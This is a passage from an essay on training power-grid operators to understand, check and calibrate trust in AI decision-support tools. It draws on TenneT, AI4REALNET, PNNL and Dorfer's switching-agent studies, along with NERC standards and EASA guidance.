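The workload result is even less informative. All three operators gave a score of exactly zero, which suggests that the tasks were too easy to show how the tool would affect someone dealing with several failures in a storm. Viebahn and colleagues also chose two of the operators because they had done very well on the first set of tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool wouldn't affect the ratings. They chose a weaker performer as the third to see whether that made a difference.

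The trust score also cannot show whether the operators trusted GridOptions the right amount. They had little experience with AI tools, were neutral about relying on them, and disagreed about how much transparency they needed. Whether a score of 69 is too high or too low depends on how often the tool gives bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no situations in which the tool offered a poor solution, so operators had no chance to catch one. Viebahn and Ayedh also work for TenneT, and operators may have been reluctant to criticise a colleague's tool.

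The three operators used the tool almost exactly as its designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a strategy would need. Viebahn and colleagues attribute this to mental models the operators had built through experience. Skipping the drawing saves time, but it could lead to surprise if the tool proposes an unusual switching action and the operator misses it.

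The designers of GridOptions hoped that a choice of strategies would discourage operators from accepting or rejecting its advice too readily, but the study did not compare the tool with a version that gives a single recommendation. Showing several options also won't protect an operator from a bad forecast, because all of them may depend on it.

TenneT has since looked at how operators might question the tool. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked senior and regional operators to think aloud as they worked during two control-room sessions. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have time to explore but can't be sure where congestion will appear, while in real time they know where it is but have to act quickly.

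GridOptions currently gives operators information but can't take any from them. Koster and colleagues propose letting an operator fix the configuration of one substation and ask for a new plan for the rest, or test a strategy designed for one weather forecast against another. In an emergency, the operator could restrict the search to one region and ask for an answer within five minutes. The tool would also warn operators when new forecasts made an adopted plan less effective.

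These design proposals could also be useful in training. An operator could learn how the optimiser responds by changing one condition and rerunning the search, much as pilots learned from Sherry and colleagues' autopilot drills. The warnings would address weak feedback, one of Woods and Sarter's three conditions for surprise.

### Learned assistants in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is closer to the harder case, in which nobody wrote the rules behind the advice. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and its partners include RTE and TenneT. Its researchers are developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic control. For the grid, reinforcement-learning agents train on a simulator called Grid2Op, and a screen called InteractiveAI shows their suggestions to an operator.

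In *AINETUS*, a presentation to an open-source energy group, Bessa explains why the project he coordinates uses learned models. The physics-based tools in control rooms are robust, but they can be too slow for real-time decisions about reconfiguring the grid. An agent can do much of the computation during training and then respond quickly when the operator needs it.

Two other parts of the system affect what operators would need to learn. One predicts when an agent is about to fail. If it works, it could warn operators when to be sceptical, even though nobody can explain the agent's recommendation. But operators would also need to know how often it misses failures and what kinds it misses.

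The other is a neural network that estimates the flow on each line. The researchers trained it to keep the power entering and leaving each point in balance, as an ordinary power-flow calculation does. This should prevent some impossible answers, but the network still approximates that calculation. If operators used it to check an agent's suggestions, they would be checking one learned model with another, and both might be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions. For an important decision, they would still want to run the ordinary calculation if there was time.

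By September 2025, the project had developed its agents and a plan for testing them. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report on the European Union's research site CORDIS, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across the three industries. The tests include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. In one early result from the report, an agent that learned by imitating example decisions did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning.

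CORDIS describes methods for testing the assistant with operators but gives no results. The researchers planned to measure trust, workload, user experience, and how people and the AI learn from each other. These measures could miss whether operators can predict the assistant's suggestions and notice the bad ones, which matters most for surprise. Bessa gave April 2026 as the planned date for integrating the components on a virtual machine at RTE, with new software releases continuing until March 2027.

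### Can an expert learn when a model will be wrong?

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tested whether a grid expert who studies a model's past successes and mistakes can tell when it will be wrong next time, which is close to the question a trainer would face. In *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores*, Fallon, Yin and Anderson (2022) tried this with one expert, who had previously trained transmission system operators.

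The model was a support-vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of cases. It classified one-minute sensor recordings from the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of the eastern half of North America, as either generator trips or other disturbances. In a generator trip, a generator suddenly disconnects and the grid's frequency drops. The researchers put the model's reliability at 85%.

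In the learning phase, the expert saw 62 recordings on a digital whiteboard, each labeled with what it was and whether the model had classified it correctly. Each mistake appeared next to two similar-looking recordings that the model had got right. The expert sorted the recordings into groups, first by what he knew about the grid and then by what seemed to cause the model's mistakes.

He found three features that seemed to go with false alarms, in which the model flagged a generator trip that hadn't happened. These were bumps in the middle of the recording, harmonic distortion and large spikes in frequency. He found no useful pattern in the generator trips that the model missed.

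He then saw 62 new recordings without labels and estimated the probability that the model would classify each one correctly. Fallon and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's own confidence scores. They also tested a novice, the project's lead researcher, who had not built the model and was not an expert on power grids.

| Score used to predict whether the model was right | Coefficient | *p*-value |
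|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 19.29 | 0.002 |
| Expert's estimate | −3.16 | 0.29 |
| Average of model and expert | 16.25 | < 0.001 |
| Novice's estimate | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average of model and novice | 6.92 | 0.002 |

A positive coefficient means the model was right more often when the score was higher. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if there were really none. Neither person's estimates were a statistically significant predictor of the model's performance, and Fallon and colleagues concluded that the learning phase had not taught the two people where the model fails.

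The expert's coefficient is actually negative. If *c* is his estimate, the published figures give

probability that the model is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(3.77 − 3.156*c*))

This works out at about 87% when he gave the model a 60% chance of being right, and about 72% when he gave it 90%. The model made only 14 mistakes on these recordings, so the reversal could easily be chance. But it undermines the researchers' suggestion that the expert's judgement was better calibrated than the novice's because his *p*-value was smaller. The novice's estimates tended to be slightly higher when the model was right.

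Averaging the expert's estimates with the model's confidence produced the strongest result in the table. His estimates were no use alone, but they may have corrected the model's confidence in some cases. However, the researchers did not test whether the combined score was significantly better than the model's, and a slightly smaller *p*-value doesn't establish that. They planned to investigate further.

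The expert's written reasons help explain why he did so poorly. He marked down one recording because it had a bump in the middle, and the model had been right about only 12 of the 17 earlier recordings with one. But the model had been right at the same rate, 71%, across all 34 recordings in the learning phase that weren't generator trips (24 of 34), so the bump didn't help predict whether it would be right. Harmonic distortion looked more promising, since the model had been right about only 7 of the 12 recordings that had it, but 12 cases are too few to show that a pattern is real.

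The expert also judged the recordings by the shapes of their curves, while the model used 28 numerical features that software had calculated from them. Two recordings could therefore look alike to him and still fall on opposite sides of the model's boundary. The researchers made this more likely by including so many similar pairs, so the test was probably harder than normal use.

The choice of examples may also have misled him about the model's overall performance. The table below uses the researchers' counts to compare the learning phase with the full set of 207 recordings.

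| Type of event | Model correct in the full set | Model correct in the learning phase | Expert's starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trip | 34 of 42 (81%) | 24 of 28 (86%) | 90% |
| Other disturbance | 137 of 165 (83%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | 70% |

The expert concluded that the model was much better at recognising generator trips than other disturbances, but in the full set it was about equally good at both. His belief fit the recordings he was tested on because the researchers had chosen them in the same proportions. In a control room, this belief would have made him too suspicious of the model in the most common cases. Trainers who collect a model's rare mistakes should also tell trainees how often each kind occurs in service.

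Fallon and colleagues planned to have trainees predict the model's decisions, find out at once whether they were right, and keep practising until they reached a minimum standard, none of which the first version included. Practice with immediate feedback helped the online workers who learned when Marvin was wrong. The planned study would also use several experts, which matters because one person's results can't show what experts in general could learn. Another weakness of the first version was that all 207 recordings came from the model's training data, so even a good result might not have applied to new events.

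PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023), a press release about the same line of research, is much more positive than the 2022 report, in which the expert's own estimates failed. It reports that people predicted the system's performance more accurately than the system did, and that in some analyses confidence scores were twice as accurate when a person provided them. It describes the same type of model, number of events and 85% reliability as the 2022 report. The researchers had presented results at a conference in the meantime, so they may have had better data, but the release doesn't give enough detail to check.

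In a separate PNNL study of how operators use advice, Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT, the neural network that recommends responses to possible equipment failures, with one pilot participant. They measured workload through questionnaires and variations in heart rate, and timed how long the participant took to put a plan in place.

The scoring method could be useful to trainers, because a grid problem often has several acceptable solutions. Wenskovitch and colleagues used one penalty for how far the grid remained outside its limits and another for how much the operator had changed. An operator who accepted a needlessly complicated recommendation could do well on the first and badly on the second, which a single score for whether the overload was gone would not show.

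### NERC's survey and advice

NERC, the North American standards body, asked 47 people about AI tools for a white paper it published in November 2024. Of these, 47% disagreed that they would know when a tool was giving them a bad answer. That is about 22 people. Even if the 47 were a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 47) ≈ 14 percentage points

so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths.

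The survey measures confidence, and pilots' answers to similar questions did not reliably show what they knew. Respondents who doubted they would notice a bad answer may have been more realistic than those who didn't. PNNL's expert had hours to study a model's mistakes and still couldn't predict them. But operators could catch some bad answers by running a power-flow calculation.

In the white paper, NERC recommends training that gives operators mental models of their AI tools. It also warns that a tool may reach its answers in ways people don't expect. This makes the recommendation harder to follow, because an instructor who explains the tool by describing how a human expert would solve the problem could teach a wrong mental model.

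NERC has also issued newer guidance connected with AI, but it concerns the power that large electricity users such as data centres consume, not the software that operators use. According to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, a NERC working group published this voluntary advice in May 2026. These users' demand can change too quickly for operators to respond.

### What the training standards require

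A white paper is only advice, but grid companies have to follow NERC's reliability standards. Two of them deal with training most directly.

NERC's *PER-005-2* applies to organisations that run transmission lines, balance supply with demand or oversee reliability across a wide area. They must use a systematic approach to develop and run training for their system operators. Each organisation first lists the real-time tasks that affect reliability on its part of the grid, using a method it has defined and documented.

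FERC, the US energy regulator, approved this version in its *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). According to the order, this version also extended the training rules to support staff and to some people who work for transmission owners and generator operators. As NERC described it, the previous version also required companies to verify that each operator could perform the listed tasks and to give every operator emergency training.

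This approach could cover a learned tool without mentioning AI. If a company's task list includes relieving an overloaded line and its operators use an AI assistant to do it, the company has an obvious reason to include the assistant in their training. But the requirement to train systematically doesn't specify how much operators should know about how a tool reaches its answers. A company could also check its operators' ability as TenneT's researchers did, using only cases in which the tool gives good advice, without learning whether they would catch a bad recommendation.

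NERC's *PER-006-1*, which took effect in April 2021, comes closer to requiring lessons in automation logic. Companies that operate power stations must teach the plant staff who control generation in real time how protection systems and remedial action schemes work, and how these can affect a generating plant. The requirement doesn't apply to operators in transmission control rooms.

Power stations and transmission operators used to share a broader requirement to be familiar with the purpose and limitations of protection systems. NERC (2016) proposed moving the power stations' part of this requirement into PER-006. It considered that its existing training standards already covered some of the transmission operators' part, and proposed to cover the rest by adding wording to its rules instead of creating a matching training requirement for them.

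PER-006 doesn't require plant-specific training, even for staff at a power station. They can meet the requirement by learning how remedial action schemes work in general, without learning the settings of the scheme that could disconnect their own generator. In the 2011 blackout, operators lacked that kind of specific knowledge about the San Onofre scheme.

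## Which parts of the aviation approach apply to a learned grid tool

NERC's standards let each company decide how much its operators learn about a tool's logic. A company that wants to teach more than the procedures could start with the four questions Mauro and colleagues proposed for autopilot modes: what the automation controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it meets or misses that target. A trainer can answer some of these questions completely for a learned tool, some partly, and some not at all.

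### Four questions for four tools

The remedial action scheme in the table below is the one from the earlier example of two parallel lines. The optimiser plans switching, and the load forecast comes from a typical neural network that predicts demand.

The switching agent is a real research system, described in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022). Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, and it won a competition for grid-control software that year. It relieves overloaded lines by rearranging connections inside substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, which are conductors that join the equipment attached to them. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the routes the power can take.

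| | Remedial action scheme | Optimiser | Load forecast | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | The power station's output | Nothing directly; it proposes plans | Nothing; it supplies a number that people and other tools use | Busbar connections, directly in simulation or through an operator |
| Data | Whether the first line is in service, and the power transferred | A model of the grid, forecasts and limits | Usually past demand, weather and the calendar | Line loads, switch positions, generation, demand and forecasts |
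| Target | Keep the second line within 250 megawatts | The best score on written criteria | None while running; training reduced its errors on past records | Training rewarded low overloads, but this doesn't fix its choices |
| Met or missed | Cuts output if the first line trips above 250 megawatts; otherwise does nothing | Returns the best plans it found, or follows a written rule if none is acceptable | Gives a number either way; any error shows up later | Rules skip it when no line is heavily loaded; otherwise it picks an action that a trainer can't predict from a rule |
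| What a trainer can answer | All four | All four, but only a run shows which plan wins | The first two | The first two and part of the last |

Even complete answers may not be enough, because operators also need to know how the grid will respond to the tool's actions. Nobody had studied this for the San Onofre scheme before the 2011 blackout.

The columns differ most on the question about the target. An autopilot in altitude hold keeps comparing the aircraft's altitude with the selected one and corrects any difference. The load forecasting model makes no such comparison. Training adjusted its parameters to reduce errors on old records, and the model now calculates a forecast from each new set of inputs. If that forecast is 10% too low, the calculation doesn't detect the error.

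### Lessons that don't depend on the parameters

A learned tool can be written as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*)

where *x* is the input, *w* is the set of parameters that training produced, and *y* is the output. In the switching agent, *y* has to come from a list of permitted actions. A trainer can teach what *x* contains and which actions are on the list, and both lessons are true for any value of *w*. Which action the tool selects does depend on *w*, and no single parameter corresponds to a rule such as "if this line is overloaded, split that substation". The trainer can run the tool on a hundred cases and show what it did, but that doesn't guarantee what it will do in the next one.

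Training should cover which inputs the tool receives, because an operator may assume it receives everything on the control-room screens. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained similar agents on a small simulated grid with 14 substations. Agents that received only the line loads learned faster than those that received all the available data, including voltages and the time of day, and performed about as well. An engineer might reasonably choose the smaller set of inputs for that reason. But an agent that receives only line loads can't respond to a low voltage unless the problem also changes those loads, and an operator should know that before relying on it.

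The list of permitted actions also limits what the tool can suggest to operators. Dorfer and colleagues' grid allowed 72,958 switching actions, too many for their computing power, so they kept the 2,000 that a brute-force search had selected most often. The agent can't propose the other 97%, so an operator who has thought of a good remedy shouldn't conclude that it is bad because the tool didn't suggest it.

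Trainers can also teach the fallback, meaning what happens when the tool isn't running or has no useful answer, because engineers write that part. Dorfer and colleagues put ordinary rules around their network:

| Heaviest line load | What the program does |
|---|---|
| In the safe range | Skips the agent, and either does nothing or moves substations back towards their default layout |
| Above 98% of the line's limit | Calls the agent to find a switching action |

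These rules work much like autopilot modes, and the mode changes indirectly when a line's load crosses 98%. The return to the default layout could surprise an operator, because a substation might change when nothing is overloaded. Dorfer and colleagues added this rule partly because the shortened list doesn't always include the actions needed to undo the agent's changes. An instructor could teach these rules the way Sherry and colleagues taught autopilot logic, with drills in which trainees predict whether the program will call the agent.

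When a vendor retrains the network, *w* changes, but the inputs, the list and the surrounding rules may stay the same. What operators had learned about those parts would then still be correct, but what they had learned about the agent's typical behavior might not be.

### Why the objective doesn't predict the behaviour

Telling operators what the agent was trained to achieve may not be enough to fill the gap. Dorfer and colleagues' reward was based on the total load on overloaded lines, which is easy to explain, but their results show that the same trained network can behave very differently depending on the program around it.

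They tested several ways of choosing actions on 520 simulated weeks and scored the agent by the share of the time it kept the grid running.

| How the program chose an action | Time running | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Took no action | 19.2% | 9 milliseconds |
| Used the network's first choice | 50.4% | 13 milliseconds |
| Simulated every action on the list, without the network | 61.1% | 153 milliseconds |
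| Simulated the network's top 25 choices and used the best | 65.3% | 34 milliseconds |

The versions in the second and fourth rows use the same network and therefore the same reward, so an operator who knew only the reward could not tell them apart.

Changing the reward can also have effects that are hard to foresee. Zetto and colleagues tried six rewards. At its best, the agent rewarded simply for keeping the grid running lasted an average of 7,937 out of 8,064 steps. An agent whose reward combined several objectives lasted only 4,484, although someone who read that reward might expect a more careful agent.

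Zetto and colleagues attribute the poor result to noise in the more complex reward, which slowed learning. The result is weaker evidence than an experiment in which an agent learned to do something its designers hadn't intended, because an agent may fail simply by learning its task badly. The effect is similar for a trainer, since in both cases the written objective poorly describes what the tool will do.

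An objective can also omit something operators care about. Dorfer and colleagues' reward counted current overloads, not those that would follow the loss of another line. They did disconnect lines at random during training, which gave the agent some incentive to leave a margin, but the size of that margin in a particular case depends on the parameters.

### No modes, no transition table and no answer key

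Several of aviation's methods depend on knowing the automation's states. The flight mode annunciator is useful because a few labels show the pilot which rules apply. A switching agent's neural network may have no distinct modes that a designer could label. Its response could shift gradually as wind output falls, or jump from one action to another after a small change in load.

An analyst needs a list of states and rules to run Rushby's comparison between the automation and the pilot's model. Javaux covered four autopilot modes with 44 rules. Dorfer and colleagues calculate that their grid could have up to 2^532 layouts, or about 10^160, without counting the different levels of demand and generation. Many of these layouts would be invalid, but the rest are still far too many to list.

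An analyst could still check the rules around the neural network by assuming that it might propose any permitted action. This check would show, for example, whether the program could ever switch a substation without the operator's approval. It would find faults in the surrounding program, but it couldn't show what an operator should expect the agent to propose.

An instructor also needs to know the correct answers. When a trainee asks why the autopilot kept climbing after a lower altitude was selected, the instructor can look up the rule. For the agent, the accurate answer may be that these inputs and parameters gave this action the highest score, which doesn't help the trainee predict the next case. A surrogate model would give a more satisfying answer, but it may match the agent least closely when the grid is under stress. An exam that asked trainees why the agent made a suggestion might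 therefore test how well they repeat a plausible story.

It makes more sense to ask whether the operator should accept the suggestion, because an examiner can work out the answer without knowing the agent's reasons.

### Checking a suggestion before using it

A pilot who selects a new altitude during altitude capture finds out what the autopilot will do by watching the aircraft. Some cockpit displays show a predicted path, but the flight management computer that predicts the path also flies it. A grid operator can test a switching action on a model of the grid before taking it, using a power-flow calculation independent of the agent that suggested the action.

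Suppose line A is at 104% of its rating and the agent suggests splitting a substation. The operator calculates the split's effect, then repeats the calculation with line C out of service.

| Situation | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Present layout | 104% | 80% |
| Present layout, if line C fails | 109% | 96% |
| After the suggested switching | 91% | 88% |
| After the switching, if line C fails | 94% | 108% |

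The suggestion solves the immediate problem, and the result would count as safe under Dorfer and colleagues' 98% rule. But the result violates the N-1 criterion, because losing line C would overload line B. The operator can reject the suggestion without knowing why the agent made it.

Rejecting it leaves line A overloaded, though, so the operator still has to find something better. The calculation can help with that too. If line B is rated at 500 megawatts, 108% means 540, which is 40 too many. Suppose each megawatt cut from a nearby power station takes 0.4 megawatts off line B in that situation. The operator could accept the switching and also reduce the station's output by

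40 / 0.4 = 100 megawatts

with other stations making up the difference. The operator would then check the whole plan again, since the replacement power might overload something else.

Dorfer and colleagues found that combining switching with changes in generation worked well in simulation. An agent that could do both kept the grid running 82.1% of the time, compared with 74.5% for changing generation alone, and needed about 60% less adjustment. The network's top switching suggestion was the best one to combine with a change in generation only 65% of the time, so operators should treat its ranking as a list of candidates to test. Testing also raised the same network's score from 50.4% to 65.3% in the simulated weeks.

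In the assistant that Dorfer and colleagues propose for control rooms, the operator tests the candidates in a power-flow simulation, considers what would happen after a further outage, and confirms one. They report that the assistant can produce recommendations in under a second, but that operators may have anything from several hours to a few minutes to act. On their grid, testing the loss of each line and generator separately would take

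186 + 62 = 248 calculations

for every candidate, or 1,240 for five. A computer can do this quickly, but an operator can't read 1,240 results in a few minutes, so the screen should show the worst outcome for each candidate first.

### What the check can miss

The power-flow calculation is independent of the agent only if its inputs are right. If the control room's data show an open switch as closed, the agent and the calculation may both be wrong in the same way. The calculation also describes the grid after it has settled, not the first seconds after a fault, and it shows the effect of a remedial action scheme only if the model includes the scheme.

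Checking suggestions also doesn't help when the agent should have raised a problem but didn't. Operators can find some of these cases by still running their usual N-1 calculations on the present grid, even when the agent has suggested nothing. A company that stopped doing this because the agent seemed reliable would lose much of the protection that the grid has and the cockpit lacks.

Operators might also stop checking suggestions after a long run of good ones, just as some of TenneT's operators skipped the substation drawing. The software could prevent this by running the calculation automatically and marking or withholding any suggestion that fails. That filter would apply its limits by rule, and trainers know how to teach rule-based automation.

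The same calculation could supply the practice cases that a trainer needs. If 1% of an agent's suggestions are bad, an operator would need to see about 300 before having a 95% chance of meeting even one bad one:

1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 95%

A trainer could instead run the agent on 10,000 recorded or simulated situations. At one second each, this would take less than three hours, plus the time for the checks. The trainer would use the power-flow calculation to find which suggestions broke a limit, then sort the roughly 100 failures into groups. Trainees could practise on a mix of these failures and good suggestions, and the trainer could tell them how rare the failures are. They could then check whether each suggestion was safe, but still not why the agent made it.

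### A load forecast has to be trusted first

At noon, an operator cannot use physics to calculate how much electricity people will use at six in the evening. The operator can compare the forecast with yesterday's demand, another forecast or the weather, but these can only help predict demand. The operator cannot check the forecast against actual demand until six.

A power-flow calculation can't make up for this, because expected demand is one of its inputs. Suppose an operator tests a plan for the evening and finds that the most heavily loaded line would reach 97% after an outage. The plan passes. If demand then turns out 5% higher everywhere, and all power stations raise their output in proportion, the simplified flow formula gives

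97% × 1.05 ≈ 102%

so the plan fails. The calculation was right for the demand it was given.

Operators can repeat the calculation with higher and lower demand, which at least shows whether the plan depends on the forecast being accurate. To choose a sensible range, they need to know how large the forecast's errors have been in similar conditions. An average over the whole year isn't enough if the errors are three times as large on holidays or during a sudden cold spell. Trainers should concentrate on teaching operators how large the errors are in different conditions and getting them into the habit of comparing the last few hours of the forecast with actual demand.

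An operator can compare an hourly forecast with the actual outcome up to 8,760 times a year. Operators can therefore learn a forecast's usual behavior on the job more easily than a switching agent's, but they will still see few examples of rare conditions.

### Should operators try to understand an opaque tool at all?

Under the approach in NERC's white paper, operators would get to know an AI tool much as they get to know a colleague. People work safely with colleagues whose thinking they can't inspect. A shift supervisor may know that one engineer is excellent on voltage problems but too optimistic about repair times, without knowing how that engineer's brain works.

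Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe similar knowledge in their framework for AI in critical infrastructure. Operators need mental models of the grid, the AI's capabilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect one another's. The framework includes "mirroring", in which the AI shows operators patterns in their own behaviour. For example, it might show an operator that they accept nearly every suggestion near the end of a shift.

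The comparison with a colleague is weaker when the tool fails in ways a person wouldn't. An engineer who handles difficult storms well can be expected to handle a routine day, but a learned model that does well in storms may not. Colleagues can also say when a problem is beyond them. Leyli-abadi et al. cite work by Marot and others on an assistant that would warn operators in advance when it had little confidence in its actions, which would help if its confidence were reliable. Retraining can also change a tool's behavior overnight, while a colleague's habits usually change slowly.

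The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects working around opacity. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and make the original unnecessary. She also disputes the common assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as a proprietary system used in US courts.

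Dorfer and colleagues' results give her argument some support on the grid. The program without a neural network simulated all 2,000 actions and chose the one that left the least congestion, so an operator could understand exactly why it made each choice. It kept the grid running 61.1% of the time. The best comparable version with the network reached 65.3%, but the network's unaided first choice did worse than the simple search.

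The network's main advantage was that its version took less than a quarter of the computing time. Speed matters more on larger grids and when a program has to plan several actions in a row, but an operator with five minutes to decide can easily wait 153 milliseconds. A company buying a learned tool could reasonably ask the vendor how a readable alternative performed on the same cases. If the difference is small, the readable tool is probably the better choice.

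However, people can still miss a readable model's mistakes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, people who could see the whole formula were worse at correcting an obvious mistake by the model, so operators would still need to practise spotting unusual cases and checking the results.

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force known for her research on situation awareness, is more pessimistic about what people can learn. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she argues that the more capable and adaptable an AI system becomes, the harder it is for people to understand it and recognise its limits. If the system keeps learning, people's mental models of it also go out of date.

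The experiments with learned models mostly support her. The students in Anderson and colleagues' experiment could describe an agent's goals but didn't get better at predicting its actions, and PNNL's grid expert studied a model's mistakes without learning to anticipate them. But her argument applies most strongly to mental models of how the tool produces its answers. Operators can still learn the tool's inputs, permitted actions and fallback, however complicated its neural network is. A company can also avoid part of the problem by freezing the parameters between tested updates, so that the tool doesn't change while people are learning to use it.

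The choice between these positions should depend on the tool. Rudin's is strongest when a readable program does nearly as well as the learned tool, as in the switching example. When it doesn't, NERC's approach is reasonable if the tool's errors follow patterns and occur often enough to collect. Endsley's warning matters most when operators can't check the tool's answers in time, because a weak mental model may then be their only protection.

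### How Europe's aviation regulator treats learned systems

Aviation faces the same decisions as learned systems move towards cockpits and air traffic control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026. EASA (2026) accepts that engineers may be unable to specify a learned system's behaviour fully in advance, as they would for conventional software, so it doesn't require a complete explanation of every answer. It says users, organisations and authorities should have the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the safety and operational context requires.

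That standard allows different explanations for different people. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers explainability for development and post-operations analysis under AI assurance, and covers human factors in a separate chapter. An engineer investigating an incident can spend days on an explanation that a pilot would have no time to read.

EASA treats training as part of human oversight, along with responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover from its mistakes. The agency considers putting a person "in the loop" insufficient on its own. It suggests that regulators ask what the system should not be used for, and whether people can realistically perform the role they are given in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A grid company that expected an operator to examine 1,240 power-flow results in five minutes would fail the second test.

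EASA also expects more evidence for a tool when nobody checks its output. A tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. If nobody does and safety depends on the results, the tool should be qualified, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater. Applied to the grid, this would require more evidence for a load forecast than for a switching assistant whose every suggestion is checked with a power-flow calculation, even though the assistant seems the more novel technology.

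Much of this is still guidance or a proposal, and it applies to aviation, not to grid companies. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. It presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and that the first covers supervised and unsupervised learning. The first would therefore cover a supervised load forecast if it were an aviation tool.

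EASA (2026) later added reinforcement learning, the method behind the switching agent, to a draft of its technical guidance. The June draft also added advanced automation that may run with nobody present, and was open for comment until August 12. In September the agency was still working towards aviation-specific requirements, as AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported from EASA's AI conference in Cologne.
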